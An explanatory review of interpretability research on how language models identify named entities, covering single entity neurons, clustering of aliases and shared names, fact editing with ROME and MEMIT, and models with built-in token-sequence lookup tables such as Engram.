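Yona and colleagues took 200 entities from PopQA, a dataset of factual questions: 48 people, 82 places, 6 organizations and 64 others, mostly films and television series. For each entity, they searched all of the model's roughly 530,000 MLP neurons for the one that responds to the name most strongly and consistently:

1. They measure each neuron's average activation μ and its standard deviation σ on 399 generic statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in".
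2. They run prompts of the form "The founder of [entity]" and "The history of [entity]", and record the neuron's activation a at the last token of the name.
3. They express each activation as a number of standard deviations from the average, z = (a − μ) / σ.
4. They compute the neuron's score and keep the neuron with the highest one.

stability = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A tiny constant in both denominators prevents division by zero. A neuron with z-values of 30 and 32 on two prompts has a mean of 31 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 961, while a neuron with values of 30 and 10 scores only 40.

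The score is less reliable with few prompts, and Yona and colleagues used only two per entity. A neuron with z-values of 3.00 and 3.01 barely responds to the name, but it scores about 1,800 because the two values happen to be close. Such coincidences don't seem to explain the results, though. The researchers repeated the search on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model with further training, and found the same neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. A near-tie between two activations would probably have disappeared with that training.

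The score also compares a name with generic statements rather than with other names, so a neuron that responds to familiar names in general could score well. *enumerating objects a model knows using entity detection* describes neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that appear to distinguish known two-token names from unknown ones. But the 200 names led to 197 different neurons. If the search had mostly found neurons of that kind, the same few would have come up repeatedly.

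Of the 200 top neurons, 198 were in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28. The two exceptions were for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words. Yona and colleagues point out that the architecture doesn't force this pattern, but their score does favor early layers. The prompts for an entity differ only in the words before its name, and in early layers attention has had little chance to carry information from those words to the name. Activations there should therefore vary less from prompt to prompt, which raises the score. This advantage can't be the whole explanation, because the neurons selected by the same score in four models from other families were generally deeper and more spread out.

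### Suppressing a neuron

To test whether recall depends on these neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3 in 20 steps. When they did this to the layer 2 neuron for Barack Obama, recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123. Recall of facts about Donald Trump, the control, stayed at 0.996.

The neuron passed a filter based on this test for 131 of the 200 entities. The filter also checked that the neuron was in an early layer and that the model had not broken down. None of the 16 neurons in layer 0 passed. Many of them belong to names whose last word does little to identify the entity, such as "Back to the Future", "Inside Out" and "Brussels Capital Region". Perhaps the search found neurons for words such as "Future" and "Region", and those neurons would not matter much for recalling facts about the film or the region.

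Yona and colleagues conclude that the neurons that passed are necessary for recall under this procedure. But multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 does more than remove its contribution. It changes the layer's output by four times what the neuron usually adds, and the model may fail because of the unusual vector it receives. Even milder interventions can give different results from one another. When Google DeepMind's researchers set Pythia's baseball neuron to zero, the loss on baseball players rose to 0.559, about twice as high as when they replaced its activation with the average. The control result for Trump shows that the damage from changing the Obama neuron is specific, but not that the model would fail to recall facts about Obama if the neuron's activation were set to zero.

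### Inserting a neuron's activation

The second experiment runs the other way. Yona and colleagues replaced the entity's name in a question with the letter X, so that the model could not tell what the question was about, and then tried to make it answer correctly by activating the entity's neuron at X. They first set the neuron activations of that layer at X to their averages over many entities. Then they changed the activation of the chosen neuron alone:

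new activation = m + α(v − m)

Here m is the neuron's average activation over entities and v is its activation for the entity in question. If m is 0.5 and v is 4.5, a strength α of 1 gives the neuron its normal activation for that entity, 4.5, while a strength of 200 gives it an activation of 800.5. They tried nine strengths from 1 to 200 and kept the best one for each entity.

The 131 entities had two questions each, and the model answered 109 of these 262 questions correctly when given the real name. On those 109, the injection succeeded 63.3% of the time. The success rate was 1.8% with only the average activations, and also 1.8% with another entity's neuron activated. One neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities, and using the top five raised this only to 42.

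Choosing the strength separately for each entity makes these figures optimistic, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Nine tries that each succeed 1.8% of the time would produce at least one success in at most about 16% of cases. The experiment also starts from an average entity. The averages contain almost none of the answers, since they scored only 1.8% by themselves, but they may mark X as some sort of entity for later layers. The experiment therefore shows that a neuron can select one entity when the model is already prepared for one, but not whether it could do so from an ordinary letter X.

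The researchers also judged most answers by their first token. This can understate the model's accuracy on long answers, or overstate it if the neuron merely promotes a word related to the name.

If one neuron's output vector helps with both questions about an entity, it must contain either several facts at once or something that later layers use to look up the answers. Yona and colleagues favour the lookup, describing the neurons as a "latent *entity vocabulary*" that gives access to facts stored across many other parts of the model. The late peaks that Kukreja and colleagues measured in the same model fit this. A more direct test of whether the vectors contain facts would be to see if a probe can read countries or professions from the output vectors of entity neurons it was not trained on.

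### One neuron for several spellings

The main evidence that the neurons represent entities is that different forms of a name often lead to the same neuron. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling. "FBI" and its full form shared a neuron in layer 2, and "Paris" written in several scripts led to a single neuron in layer 1. Such matches are very unlikely to be accidental, because there are about 530,000 neurons to choose from.

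The misspellings are the weakest part of this evidence. A variant that changes only "Barack" leaves the last token unchanged, so a neuron that responds to "Obama" alone would still respond. The list of 200 entities does not include Michelle Obama, the obvious check. The acronym is more convincing, because "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" have no words in common. It would still help to know whether the neuron responds to other names that end in "Bureau of Investigation".

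"Paris" is also tokenized differently in different scripts. But a model trained on many languages may learn similar embeddings for those tokens, since they occur in similar contexts. The neuron in layer 1 could then respond to what the embeddings already share, without computing that the words name the same city.

### Madrid and Atlético de Madrid

The list of neurons that Yona and colleagues published suggests a problem with their interpretation. The city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron. Japan shares a neuron with the Empire of Japan, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. These are the only pairs in the list that share a neuron, and both names in each pair end in the same word.

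An abstract entity representation should distinguish a city from a football club. The Madrid neuron passed the suppression test for both, so recall about both depends on it and it can't be specific to either. The Troy neuron passed for Troy but not for Helen, as expected if it represents only the place. The Empire of Japan is a less serious problem than the Madrid club, because it is arguably the same country as Japan at an earlier time.

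The prompts may have encouraged this sharing. "The history of Japan" and "The history of Empire of Japan" both end in "of Japan", so a layer that depends mainly on nearby tokens receives nearly the same input. But the last token doesn't always determine the top neuron. "Mexico" and "New Mexico" are the only other names in the list that end in the same word, and they have different top neurons. The one for "New Mexico" passed the suppression test, and it presumably responds to "New" as well as "Mexico".

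| Names | Same last word? | Same entity? | Same top neuron? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid, Atlético de Madrid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Troy, Helen of Troy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan, Empire of Japan | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| Mexico, New Mexico | Yes | No | No |
| Jesus, Jesus in Islam | No | Arguably | No |
| FBI, its full form | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Paris" in several scripts | No | Yes | Yes |

Each neuron may represent the familiar word or phrase at the end of the name, however it is written. This fits the pattern better than the last token or the entity, neither of which explains every row. "New Mexico" is such a phrase, while in "Helen of Troy" the early layers may treat "Troy" as a separate unit. "Jesus in Islam" would lead to a neuron for Islam. The neurons would then be more abstract than a key built only from tokens, but less specific than a representation of the entity.

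Seven cases are too few to settle the matter, and a list of top neurons leaves out the runners-up. Atlético de Madrid could have another neuron of its own that responds almost as consistently as the one it shares with the city. The model may also still be merging the name's tokens in these layers, in which case a search restricted to slightly later layers might separate the club from the city. A good test would use many more names that share their last word with another name, such as Real Madrid and Michelle Obama, and check whether suppressing one entity's neuron also harms recall of facts about the others.

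### Neurons for names that need no merging

Just over half of the 200 names are single words, and many of these are probably single tokens. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), Qwen's developers added common words from Chinese and other languages to cl100k_base, GPT-4's vocabulary, for a total of about 152,000 tokens. Qwen2.5 appears to follow the same design. Zai and Klampanos (2026), in *Peek2*, list it among the models whose tokenizers split text into word-sized chunks as cl100k does.

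A vocabulary of this size should keep frequent names such as "Paris", "London" and "Japan" whole when they follow a space, as they do in these prompts, but it still splits rare names. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives an example for a Qwen model in which the name of a Bulgarian waterfall, Raysko Praskalo, is split into five tokens, while the word "waterfall" stays whole. "Vajiralongkorn", the name of the king of Thailand, which is on the list of 200, must also take several tokens, although it is a single word.

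Paris, London and Japan all have early neurons that passed the suppression test. If each name is one token, these neurons have no tokens to merge, but the model still uses them for recall. This supports what Choe and colleagues found when they traced one-token names, with more specific evidence from individual neurons instead of whole layers.

These neurons may still be building lookup keys. Later layers have to retrieve facts about both "Paris" and "Kuala Lumpur", which would be easier if both names arrived in the same format. A neuron for "Paris" could convert the token into that format without adding a fact about the city. Such neurons could also help determine what an ambiguous name refers to, such as "Georgia", "Prince" or "Up", all of which are on the list and passed.

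Some of these neurons may only detect a token. *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B* notes that some neurons in Llama models respond strongly to one token, such as "Android". If the neuron for "Paris" responds to the token and adds more of the token's embedding direction to the state, reversing the neuron's sign could cancel part of the embedding and make the name hard to recognize. Recall would then suffer even if the model could recall the facts without the neuron. Setting the neuron to zero would help rule this out. So would reporting the results separately for one-token and longer names, which would require only the tokenizer and the existing list.

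### Weaker results in other models

The results are much weaker outside Qwen2.5-7B. Yona and colleagues tested the same 200 entities in four other models, kept the neurons that passed the suppression test, and then ran the injection test. For this comparison, they injected the top five neurons instead of one. An entity passed if injection restored at least 30% of the probability the right answer had with the real name and clearly beat both controls.

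| Model | Passed suppression (of 200) | Also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

OLMo's success rate of 23 out of 37 is about as high as Qwen's, but suppressing a neuron in OLMo also affected recall of the control entity, so its neurons may be less specific. In the four models outside the Qwen family, other forms of a name led to exactly the same neuron in only 30–50% of attempts.

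Results were mixed even in Qwen3-8B, a close relative. The top neurons were again in early layers, but comparing Obama with Trump gave a noisy result, while comparing London with Paris gave a cleaner one. Only 42 of the 200 entities passed a stricter version of the filter. Further training matters less than the choice of model, as 123 neurons still passed in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Yona and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may explain the differences. Another explanation is that models such as Llama identify entities just as early but use many neurons to do it, so a method that looks for one neuron at a time would find little. The weak results are therefore evidence against single entity neurons as a general mechanism, but are less informative about whether early layers identify entities.

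They also make it easier to reconcile Yona and colleagues' results with the athlete study, in which researchers could not trace the lookup of an athlete's sport to particular neurons in Pythia 2.8B. A neuron that identifies an entity does not have to store facts about it, and those facts could still be spread over thousands of later neurons.

The two studies' results conflict on whether a single neuron can affect recall of every fact about a person. If Pythia had a neuron for Michael Jordan like the one Qwen seems to have for Obama, removing it should have harmed recall of all nine facts about him. Google DeepMind's researchers also saw no relationship in scatter plots of the neurons' effects, where a neuron with a large effect on every fact should have stood out. But replacing a neuron's activation with its average is a much gentler intervention than reversing its sign. Running the stability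 search on Pythia with the athletes' names, and using the same intervention in both models, would show how much of the conflict comes from the method. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, or any independent replication or critique of the entity neurons, since April 2026.

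## Aliases, shared names and edited facts

Aliases and shared names are where a key built from a name's tokens and an abstract entity representation should differ most clearly.

### Grouping mentions by entity

Sakata and colleagues tested both cases by checking whether a model's states form one group per entity. They used about 160,000 sentences mentioning 7,877 entities and recorded the state at the last token of each mention. They then scored each layer as follows:

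1. They average the states of all mentions of an entity to find its centre.
2. They assign each state to the nearest centre, which gives every centre a cluster of states.
3. They compute each cluster's purity, the share of its states that belong to its most common entity, and its inverse purity, the share of the entity's own states that ended up there.
4. They combine the two into one score, the harmonic mean.

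For example, if the footballer Pelé has ten mentions and his cluster contains eight of them plus two mentions of Maradona, both measures are 0.8, and so is the score.

With thousands of dimensions this score means little, because each state helps to determine its own entity's centre. Suppose every state is a random vector of length one, perpendicular to all the others, and every entity has n mentions. Then

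squared distance to the state's own centre = 1 − 1/n

squared distance to any other centre = 1 + 1/n

and every state ends up in the right cluster, although the vectors contain no information. Random vectors did in fact score 0.99 in 4,096 dimensions, but only 0.01 in 20.

Sakata and colleagues therefore reduced the states to 20 dimensions, and Llama-2-7B still scored 0.91. Scores peaked about a fifth of the way through the models, in layers 6 to 8 of Llama-2-7B. The researchers concluded that the information needed to identify an entity occupies a small linear subspace in early layers.

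However, they reduced the dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. They don't describe choosing the directions on some states and testing them on others. FastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context, scored 0.85 after the same reduction, so fitting into 20 dimensions is not unique to entity representations.

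### Shared words and informative sentences

Many of the names in this data are easy, so Sakata and colleagues also scored them by difficulty. A name is ambiguous if its mentions are spread over several entities. "Ohio" nearly always means the state, but "Oxford" can be the city, the university or a town in Mississippi. For aliases, they counted the character edits needed to turn one name into the other and divided by the length of the longer name. Turning "Mennea" into "Pietro Mennea" takes 7 insertions, and the longer name has 13 characters, so the score is 0.54.

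The table shows each model's best layer, with scores averaged over the range from easy to hard.

| What represents the name | Shared names | Aliases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| FastText | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| One random vector per name | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| A new random vector for every mention | 0.67 | 0.00 |

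FastText scored 0.61 on aliases using only the names, without access to the sentence. Many aliases have similar wording, like "Emmy Awards" and "Emmys", and FastText gives words with related meanings similar vectors. GPT-2 scored only slightly higher. The larger models beat FastText by about 0.2, but they could also use the rest of the sentence.

That advantage was unusually large. Sakata and colleagues gave the models each sentence twice in a row and recorded the states at the second mention of the name, so attention could draw on every word in the sentence, including those after the name. Sentences about the Māori All Blacks probably tend to mention rugby and New Zealand, whichever name they use for the team. States that contained only the topic would then cluster together without identifying the team. One could test this by replacing every name with the same neutral word and clustering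 again.

The scores for Llama-2-7B change differently over the layers for the two problems:

| Layers run | Shared names | Aliases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

The representations of a name shared by different entities separate almost completely in the first layer, where attention can only gather the embeddings of other tokens. This looks more like copying words from the sentence than identifying who or what the name refers to. The representations of aliases take about three layers to become similar, and they diverge again later. This timing fits an early stage that links different names for the same entity, but it could also reflect the few layers a model needs to merge the tokens of each name.

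All five models did much worse on aliases that share few characters. Llama-2-7B scored about 0.5 on this group, which includes the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as "Taugrés".

### Asking the same question under another name

A short question with no surrounding text gives a model little context to help it. When Sakata and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B where organizations have their headquarters and when they were founded, it gave its most common answer 71% of the time for organizations whose aliases were similar, but only 39% of the time for those whose aliases were very different. They used only 20 organizations of each kind. Even a change of word order can matter. The model gave 1847 as the founding year of the Holy Cross Brothers, but 1845 for the Brothers of Holy Cross.

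*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) did this on a much larger scale, taking alternative names from Wikipedia redirects, such as "NYT" for The New York Times. In a pilot with Pythia-12B and 14,489 pairs of questions, changing the name changed whether the answer was right in 23.7% of pairs. The model was wrong both times in nearly half the pairs, so this figure understates the problem. The paper's counts imply that when Pythia-12B answered correctly with the main name, it answered wrongly with the other name about 40% of the time.

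In the main study, which covered 13 models, differences in spelling or punctuation did the least harm. Aliases and abbreviations did more, and initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult. Pythia-12B correctly called David Guetta a DJ but took Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, for an actor. It also gave the wrong sport for the footballer José García Castro, but the right one when he was called "Pepillo II".

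Nishida and colleagues counted names in the training data of ten models and found that the total number of mentions of an entity, under any name, helped to predict accuracy, as did the frequency of the name used in the question. For Pythia-12B, total mentions had a correlation of 0.14 with accuracy after controlling for the name's frequency, while the name's frequency had a correlation of 0.07 after controlling for total mentions. If each name had its own separate store of facts, accuracy should depend on how often the model had seen that name, and mentions under other names should not help to predict it.

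So facts learned under one name seem to be partly available under others. But the correlations are small, and texts about a famous person often give several names together, which would let a model learn the same fact separately under each name.

### Editing a fact under one name

An edit provides a more direct test. Researchers change a fact under one name, then ask about it under another. With ROME, the effect on the alias depends on how much the two names' keys overlap. In the notation used earlier, with k\* for the edited name's key and k for the alias's,

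share of the edit that reaches the alias = (C⁻¹k\*)·k ÷ (C⁻¹k\*)·k\*

The alias gets the full change if the share is 1 and keeps its old output if the share is 0. A failure on the alias therefore suggests that the keys in the edited layer still depend on which name is used.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, included this test in their benchmark, RippleEdits. For example, after editing a model to give the musician Prince a new sibling, they ask it who Prince Roger Nelson's sibling is. Edits carried over to aliases at least 86.8% of the time with every model and method they tried. They counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand, which excludes most aliases the model doesn't know.

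In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) used 120 edits from the same benchmark, apparently without these filters, and got lower scores. They also report results for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers.

| Model | Method and edited layers | Edited name | Alias | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME, 17 | 96% | 53% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT, 13–17 | 55% | 22% | 0% |
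| Llama-2-7B | ROME, 5 | 99% | 73% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT, 4–8 | 98% | 79% | 3% |

The missing filters could explain much of the gap, since an edit is unlikely to reach an alias that the model has never linked to the person. The editing method also affects alias scores. On 100 edits from RippleEdits, *SUIT* (2025) reports alias scores of 100% for two newer methods and 13% for MEMIT. MEMIT also preserved few of the other correct answers in that test, so many of its edits may simply have damaged the model.

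In *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the newest large benchmark, ROME edits to Llama-3.1-8B left accuracy on related questions at about 51%, the same as before editing. Many of those questions combine an alias with several steps of reasoning, so the result is weaker evidence about aliases in particular.

### Why an edit can reach an alias

The high scores show that an edit made under one name can affect another, which would be hard to explain if the two names' keys in the edited layers were unrelated. The model may have resolved the alias before the edited layer. ROME edits layer 5 of Llama-2-7B, and the alias score that Sakata and colleagues measured was already 0.81 after five layers, close to its peak. Those five layers could build an abstract entity representation, which layer 5 then uses as its key.

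Shared tokens are another possibility. "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" end in different tokens, but attention can bring "Prince" to the end of the longer name. Shared attributes could also make the keys overlap, if early layers have already added "musician" and "Minneapolis" to both. The edit should then also spread to similar people. Meng and colleagues found little such spread in GPT-2 XL, so shared attributes are a less likely explanation for most alias successes, although the two benchmarks use different facts.

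Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome?*, found an example of the opposite pattern. After an edit that made GPT-2 say cheese comes from cow dung, the French word "fromage" still gave the old answer. But the edit also made "milk" a less likely answer for cheddar, feta and gouda, and with some prompts it changed the answer. An edit to an entity representation should instead change the answer for "fromage" and not for feta. Overlapping attributes would explain the effect on other cheeses. The failure on "fromage" is weaker evidence, because GPT-2 was trained mostly on English text and may represent the word poorly. Thibodeau warns that the results depended heavily on the prompts.

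Editing more layers one at a time would help distinguish these explanations. If the model resolves an alias in layer 4, an edit in layer 6 should carry over to the alias, but an edit in layer 2 should not. Shared tokens should also produce some overlap in the earliest layers.

### Descriptions instead of names

A description such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records" refers to Prince without sharing any part of his name. In the table, edits hardly ever carried over to such descriptions, and even with the filters of Cohen and colleagues, ROME succeeded only 38% of the time in GPT-2 XL. Thibodeau saw the same when he edited a model to give English as the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. The model used the new fact when the prompt contained her name, but still answered "French" when the prompt referred to her through one of her films.

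These failures don't show that names have separate keys, because the model first has to work out whom the description refers to, and it may do so only after the edited layer. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) describes work by Biran and colleagues on such two-step questions. They found that models identify the unnamed entity fairly early but take the second step late. Copying later states back into earlier layers corrected up to 66% of wrong answers. In those cases, the model evidently formed a usable representation of the entity, but too late for the layers that could have looked up the fact.

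Cárdenas Piepereit also tested how closely the state after a description matches the state for a name, using 200 everyday objects and three small models. In the middle layers, the state after a description was more similar to the state for the right name than to the states for comparable names. But copying that single state into another prompt halfway through the model did little to make the model produce the name. The prompts also ended with "This object is called", so part of the similarity could come from the model predicting the name as the next word.

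### When two entities share a name

Nobody seems to have published a layer-by-layer comparison of two people with the same full name. The nearest example is a plot by Sakata and colleagues of Llama-2-7B's hidden states for "Georgia". The country and the US state are mixed together before the first layer and clearly separate by layer 8. The plot compares only these two layers, but the average scores suggest that most of the separation happens much earlier than layer 8.

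Sakata and colleagues also inserted a name's state in place of X in the question "Does X refer to A or B?" The wrong option was the entity with the most similar state, such as San Francisco for San Diego. With states from early layers, Llama-2-13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the state helps to identify the entity, but a key would be enough when the two options have different names. A better test would offer two entities that share a name, with a short description of each.

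*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) swapped states between two contexts for ordinary ambiguous words in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. Early swaps had little effect on the next predicted words, while late swaps made them match the other context. Early layers may still use the context, because after an early swap, later layers can read the original context again through attention and undo the change.

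Editing could also test how the early layers handle shared names. ROME's averaged key contains little information about which of the two Michael Jordans is meant. If the early layers only build a key from the name, changing the basketball player's sport should also change answers about the computer scientist, even in a text about machine learning. If they distinguish the two men, answers about the computer scientist should stay the same.

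### Which alias tests are strong

The choice of names largely determines how much an alias test can show.

| Names | Words in common | Value as a test |
|---|---|---|
| J. M. Coetzee, J M Coetzee | All | Weak: only the punctuation differs |
| Prince, Prince Roger Nelson | "Prince" | Moderate: the shared word could link the keys |
| cheese, fromage | None | Weak in GPT-2, which may not know the French word |
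| David Guetta, Jack Back | None | Weak in Pythia-12B, which gets the pseudonym's occupation wrong |
| Muhammad Ali, Cassius Clay | None | Strong, if the model knows both names |

The text around the names matters just as much, and the clustering scores are weak evidence because the sentences contain so many hints. Asking a bare question gives better evidence. Editing a fact and then asking a bare question is better still, because the model can't infer a false fact from the sound of a name. Even then, researchers need to compare the results with those for similar people to rule out shared attributes.

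None of the published tests meets all these conditions. Cohen and colleagues come closest, since they use bare questions and check that the model knew the answers beforehand. Their test would be much stronger if they reported alias scores separately for names with no words in common, which would require no new edits.

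## Models built with an explicit table of token sequences

Some language models released since early 2026 contain a large table of stored vectors and use the last few tokens of the text to look up vectors in it. In January 2026, Cheng, Tian and colleagues introduced one such design, DeepSeek's Engram, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They argue that ordinary models have to use their early layers to imitate such a table, which wastes depth.

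Their illustration comes from *Patchscopes*, which decoded the state at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" layer by layer. Layers 1 and 2 gave a country in the United Kingdom, layer 4 a royal title, and layer 5 the wife of the Prince of Wales. Diana appeared only at layer 6. A table with an entry for the phrase could identify her in one step. If such a table takes over work from the early layers, comparing models with and without one should show what that work is.

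### From the last tokens to a stored vector

At "nea" in "Pietro Mennea", Engram would do the following:

1. It converts each token to a standard form, so that "A", "a" and "á" count as the same token. This reduces the number of distinct tokens by 23%, from about 129,000 to 99,000.
2. It takes the last two and the last three standard tokens, here "men", "nea" and "ro", "men", "nea".
3. It applies eight hash functions to each of these sequences. Each function turns the sequence into a row number in a table of its own, with about 2.3 million rows.
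4. It fetches the sixteen rows and joins them into one vector, e, with 1,280 entries.
5. It multiplies a transformed version of e by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and adds the result to the residual stream.

"Piet" lies outside the three-token window, so other parts of the model have to supply it.

The 99,000 standard tokens can form nearly 10 billion pairs, over 4,000 for every row of a table, so different pairs often share a row. But two pairs that share a row in one table almost never share a row in all eight. The combination of rows therefore identifies the pair, just as a combination of shared neurons can identify a name.

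The gate depends on how well the stored vector fits the current state:

gate = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the state and k is a linear transformation of e, both rescaled to length √d. The state has d = 2,560 entries, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Leaving out some learned scaling, a cosine similarity of 0.1 between h and k gives a gate of 0.99, a similarity of 0 gives 0.5, and −0.1 gives 0.01, so even a slightly negative similarity removes almost all of the stored vector.

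Engram uses hash-and-lookup by design, whereas in Pythia it was a hypothesis about trained MLP layers. Engram's hash functions are fixed in advance and contain no knowledge about anyone. They map "Michael Jordan" to the same rows whether the name refers to the basketball player or the computer scientist. The gate can scale the stored vector up or down depending on the context, but it can't replace the basketball player's vector with the computer scientist's.

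Cheng and colleagues put tables in layers 2 and 15 of a 30-layer model, Engram-27B. They compared it with MoE-27B, a mixture-of-experts model without tables that has the same number of parameters, does about the same amount of computation per token and was trained on the same 262 billion tokens. To make room for the tables, they cut the number of alternative MLPs per layer from 72 in MoE-27B to 55 in Engram-27B.

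### Gates at the ends of names

In the examples that Cheng and colleagues published, the gates open at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", but also at the end of "By the way". That phrase doesn't name an entity, so the table must do more than add facts about entities.

These examples show only some of the model's gates. Its residual stream has four parallel branches, each with its own gate in each of the two layers, so each token has eight gates. The researchers say that not all of them show an interpretable pattern, and they displayed the ones that best matched the completion of phrases.

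Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, measured gates more systematically in a later model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The model's tables cover sequences of up to four tokens and make up 40% of its stored size. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one branch's gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". In a sample of 115 million tokens, the two-token rows the model reads at "The" came up about half a million times, and those for "Pianoplayers" came up at most 15 times.

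Across 4,000 questions about mostly obscure entities, the rank correlation between a row's frequency and its gate in layer 2 was −0.40. The correlation was also negative in ordinary English, Chinese and computer code, so large gates tend to accompany rare sequences in general, not only names. This fits merging, since rare sequences are the hardest for a model to recognize without help, but it fits enrichment equally well.

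The gate for a given row also varied less between contexts in layer 2 than in layer 15. In a set of English reading passages, the 90th percentile of a row's squared gate was typically 2.0 times the 10th percentile in layer 2 and 4.3 times in layer 15. The early table therefore seems to contribute much the same thing whatever the text is about.

### Earlier predictions and deeper representations

If a table saves early layers some work, the model should reach a given stage of processing at an earlier layer. Cheng and colleagues first tested this by using the logit lens to measure how far each layer's prediction was from the model's final one. Engram-27B's predictions were closer to its final ones than MoE-27B's were to its own, and the difference between the models was largest in the early layers.

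But a table of short sequences can improve early predictions without recognizing any names. After "Alexander the", a stored vector could make "Great" a more likely prediction simply because that word often comes next. Simple statistical models have long predicted text this way.

The second test is more relevant because it used only the states at the last token of names. Cheng and colleagues compared the two models' layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which computes how similar the states of every pair of names are in each layer, then checks whether two layers have the same pattern of similarities. This works even if the models use different directions for the same feature. Layer 5 of Engram-27B best matched layers around layer 12 of MoE-27B.

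This match is a weighted average over the five most similar layers. For the first layer, the average is about 3 even if the two models are identical, because there are no earlier layers to include. This problem disappears at layer 5, so it can't explain a shift of seven layers.

CKA doesn't show what the matching layers contain. Two layers would match if both grouped basketball players together, but they would also match if both gave names keys that were nearly perpendicular to one another, because all pairs of names would then be equally dissimilar in both layers.

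Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Lngram*, repeated both tests with a table whose key comes from the model's state instead of its tokens, which is closer to how an ordinary MLP layer works. Their model converts each state into a series of four-bit codes and uses the last two or three as the key. Predictions again became readable earlier, except in layer 1, and the middle layers resembled layers two or three places deeper in the model without a table.

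They also removed one of the 24 layers from the model with the table. It still averaged 52.1% on five benchmarks, compared with 51.5% for the 24-layer model without a table. The table thus seems to make up for about one layer, although the difference is small and they didn't train a 23-layer model without a table.

### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues tested what the table contributes by suppressing its output in the trained Engram-27B. The model kept 29–44% of its scores on factual questions but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. Chen and colleagues later set every table row to zero in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a single table in layer 2. The results table gives the share of each score that remained.

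| Test | Engram-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about mostly obscure entities) | not reported | 30% | 67% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 29% | 83% | 87% |
| NQ-open (questions people typed into a search engine) | not reported | 71% | 84% |
| C3 (reading comprehension) | 93% | not reported | not reported |

In the two newer models, the loss is greatest for obscure entities. Chen and colleagues report that DeepSeek's answers stay well formed but give the wrong facts. They conclude that the tables hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Cheng and colleagues go further and call the table the primary store of such knowledge in Engram-27B.

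The results don't establish this, for the same reason that deleting early MLP layers doesn't show where an ordinary model stores facts. Recall would fail just as badly if the table's rows contained only lookup keys. In either case, reading comprehension would suffer less than recall, because attention can copy the answer from the text.

Cheng and colleagues also point out that the model never ran without its table during training, so part of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input.

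### Whether ordinary early layers do the same work

MoE-27B, which has no table, scored 48.8% on TriviaQA and 19.2% on PopQA, close to Engram-27B's 50.7% and 19.4%. An ordinary model can evidently recall about as many facts without a table. But Engram-27B falls to about 15% on TriviaQA when its table is turned off, so its other layers did not learn to recall as many facts on their own. The two models organize recall differently, so the table's role in Engram-27B is only indirect evidence about what the early layers do in MoE-27B.

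The table helped reasoning more than factual recall. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the score rose from 50.9% to 55.9%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the depth that the table frees up. They similarly argue that attention should no longer have to gather neighbouring tokens. When the model had to find several facts planted in a long text, it scored 97.0%, compared with 84.2% for a baseline with the same pre-training loss. However, they did not report whether early attention heads attended less to neighbouring tokens.

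*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) did not find the same gain in reasoning. With total parameters held fixed, the models scored 65.4–65.6% on BIG-Bench Hard with tables of various sizes and 65.7% without a table. Converting tokens to a standard form also gave no consistent benefit, although removing that step clearly hurt Engram.

Their results on where to put the table are a bigger problem for the idea that it reduces the work of early layers. An ordinary model should have finished merging a name's tokens by layer 25, so a table there would come too late to save any of that work.

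| Position of a single table | Loss in Cheng and colleagues' 12-layer model | Loss in the Qwen Team's model |
|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.808 | 1.585 |
| Layer 2 | 1.770 | 1.541 |
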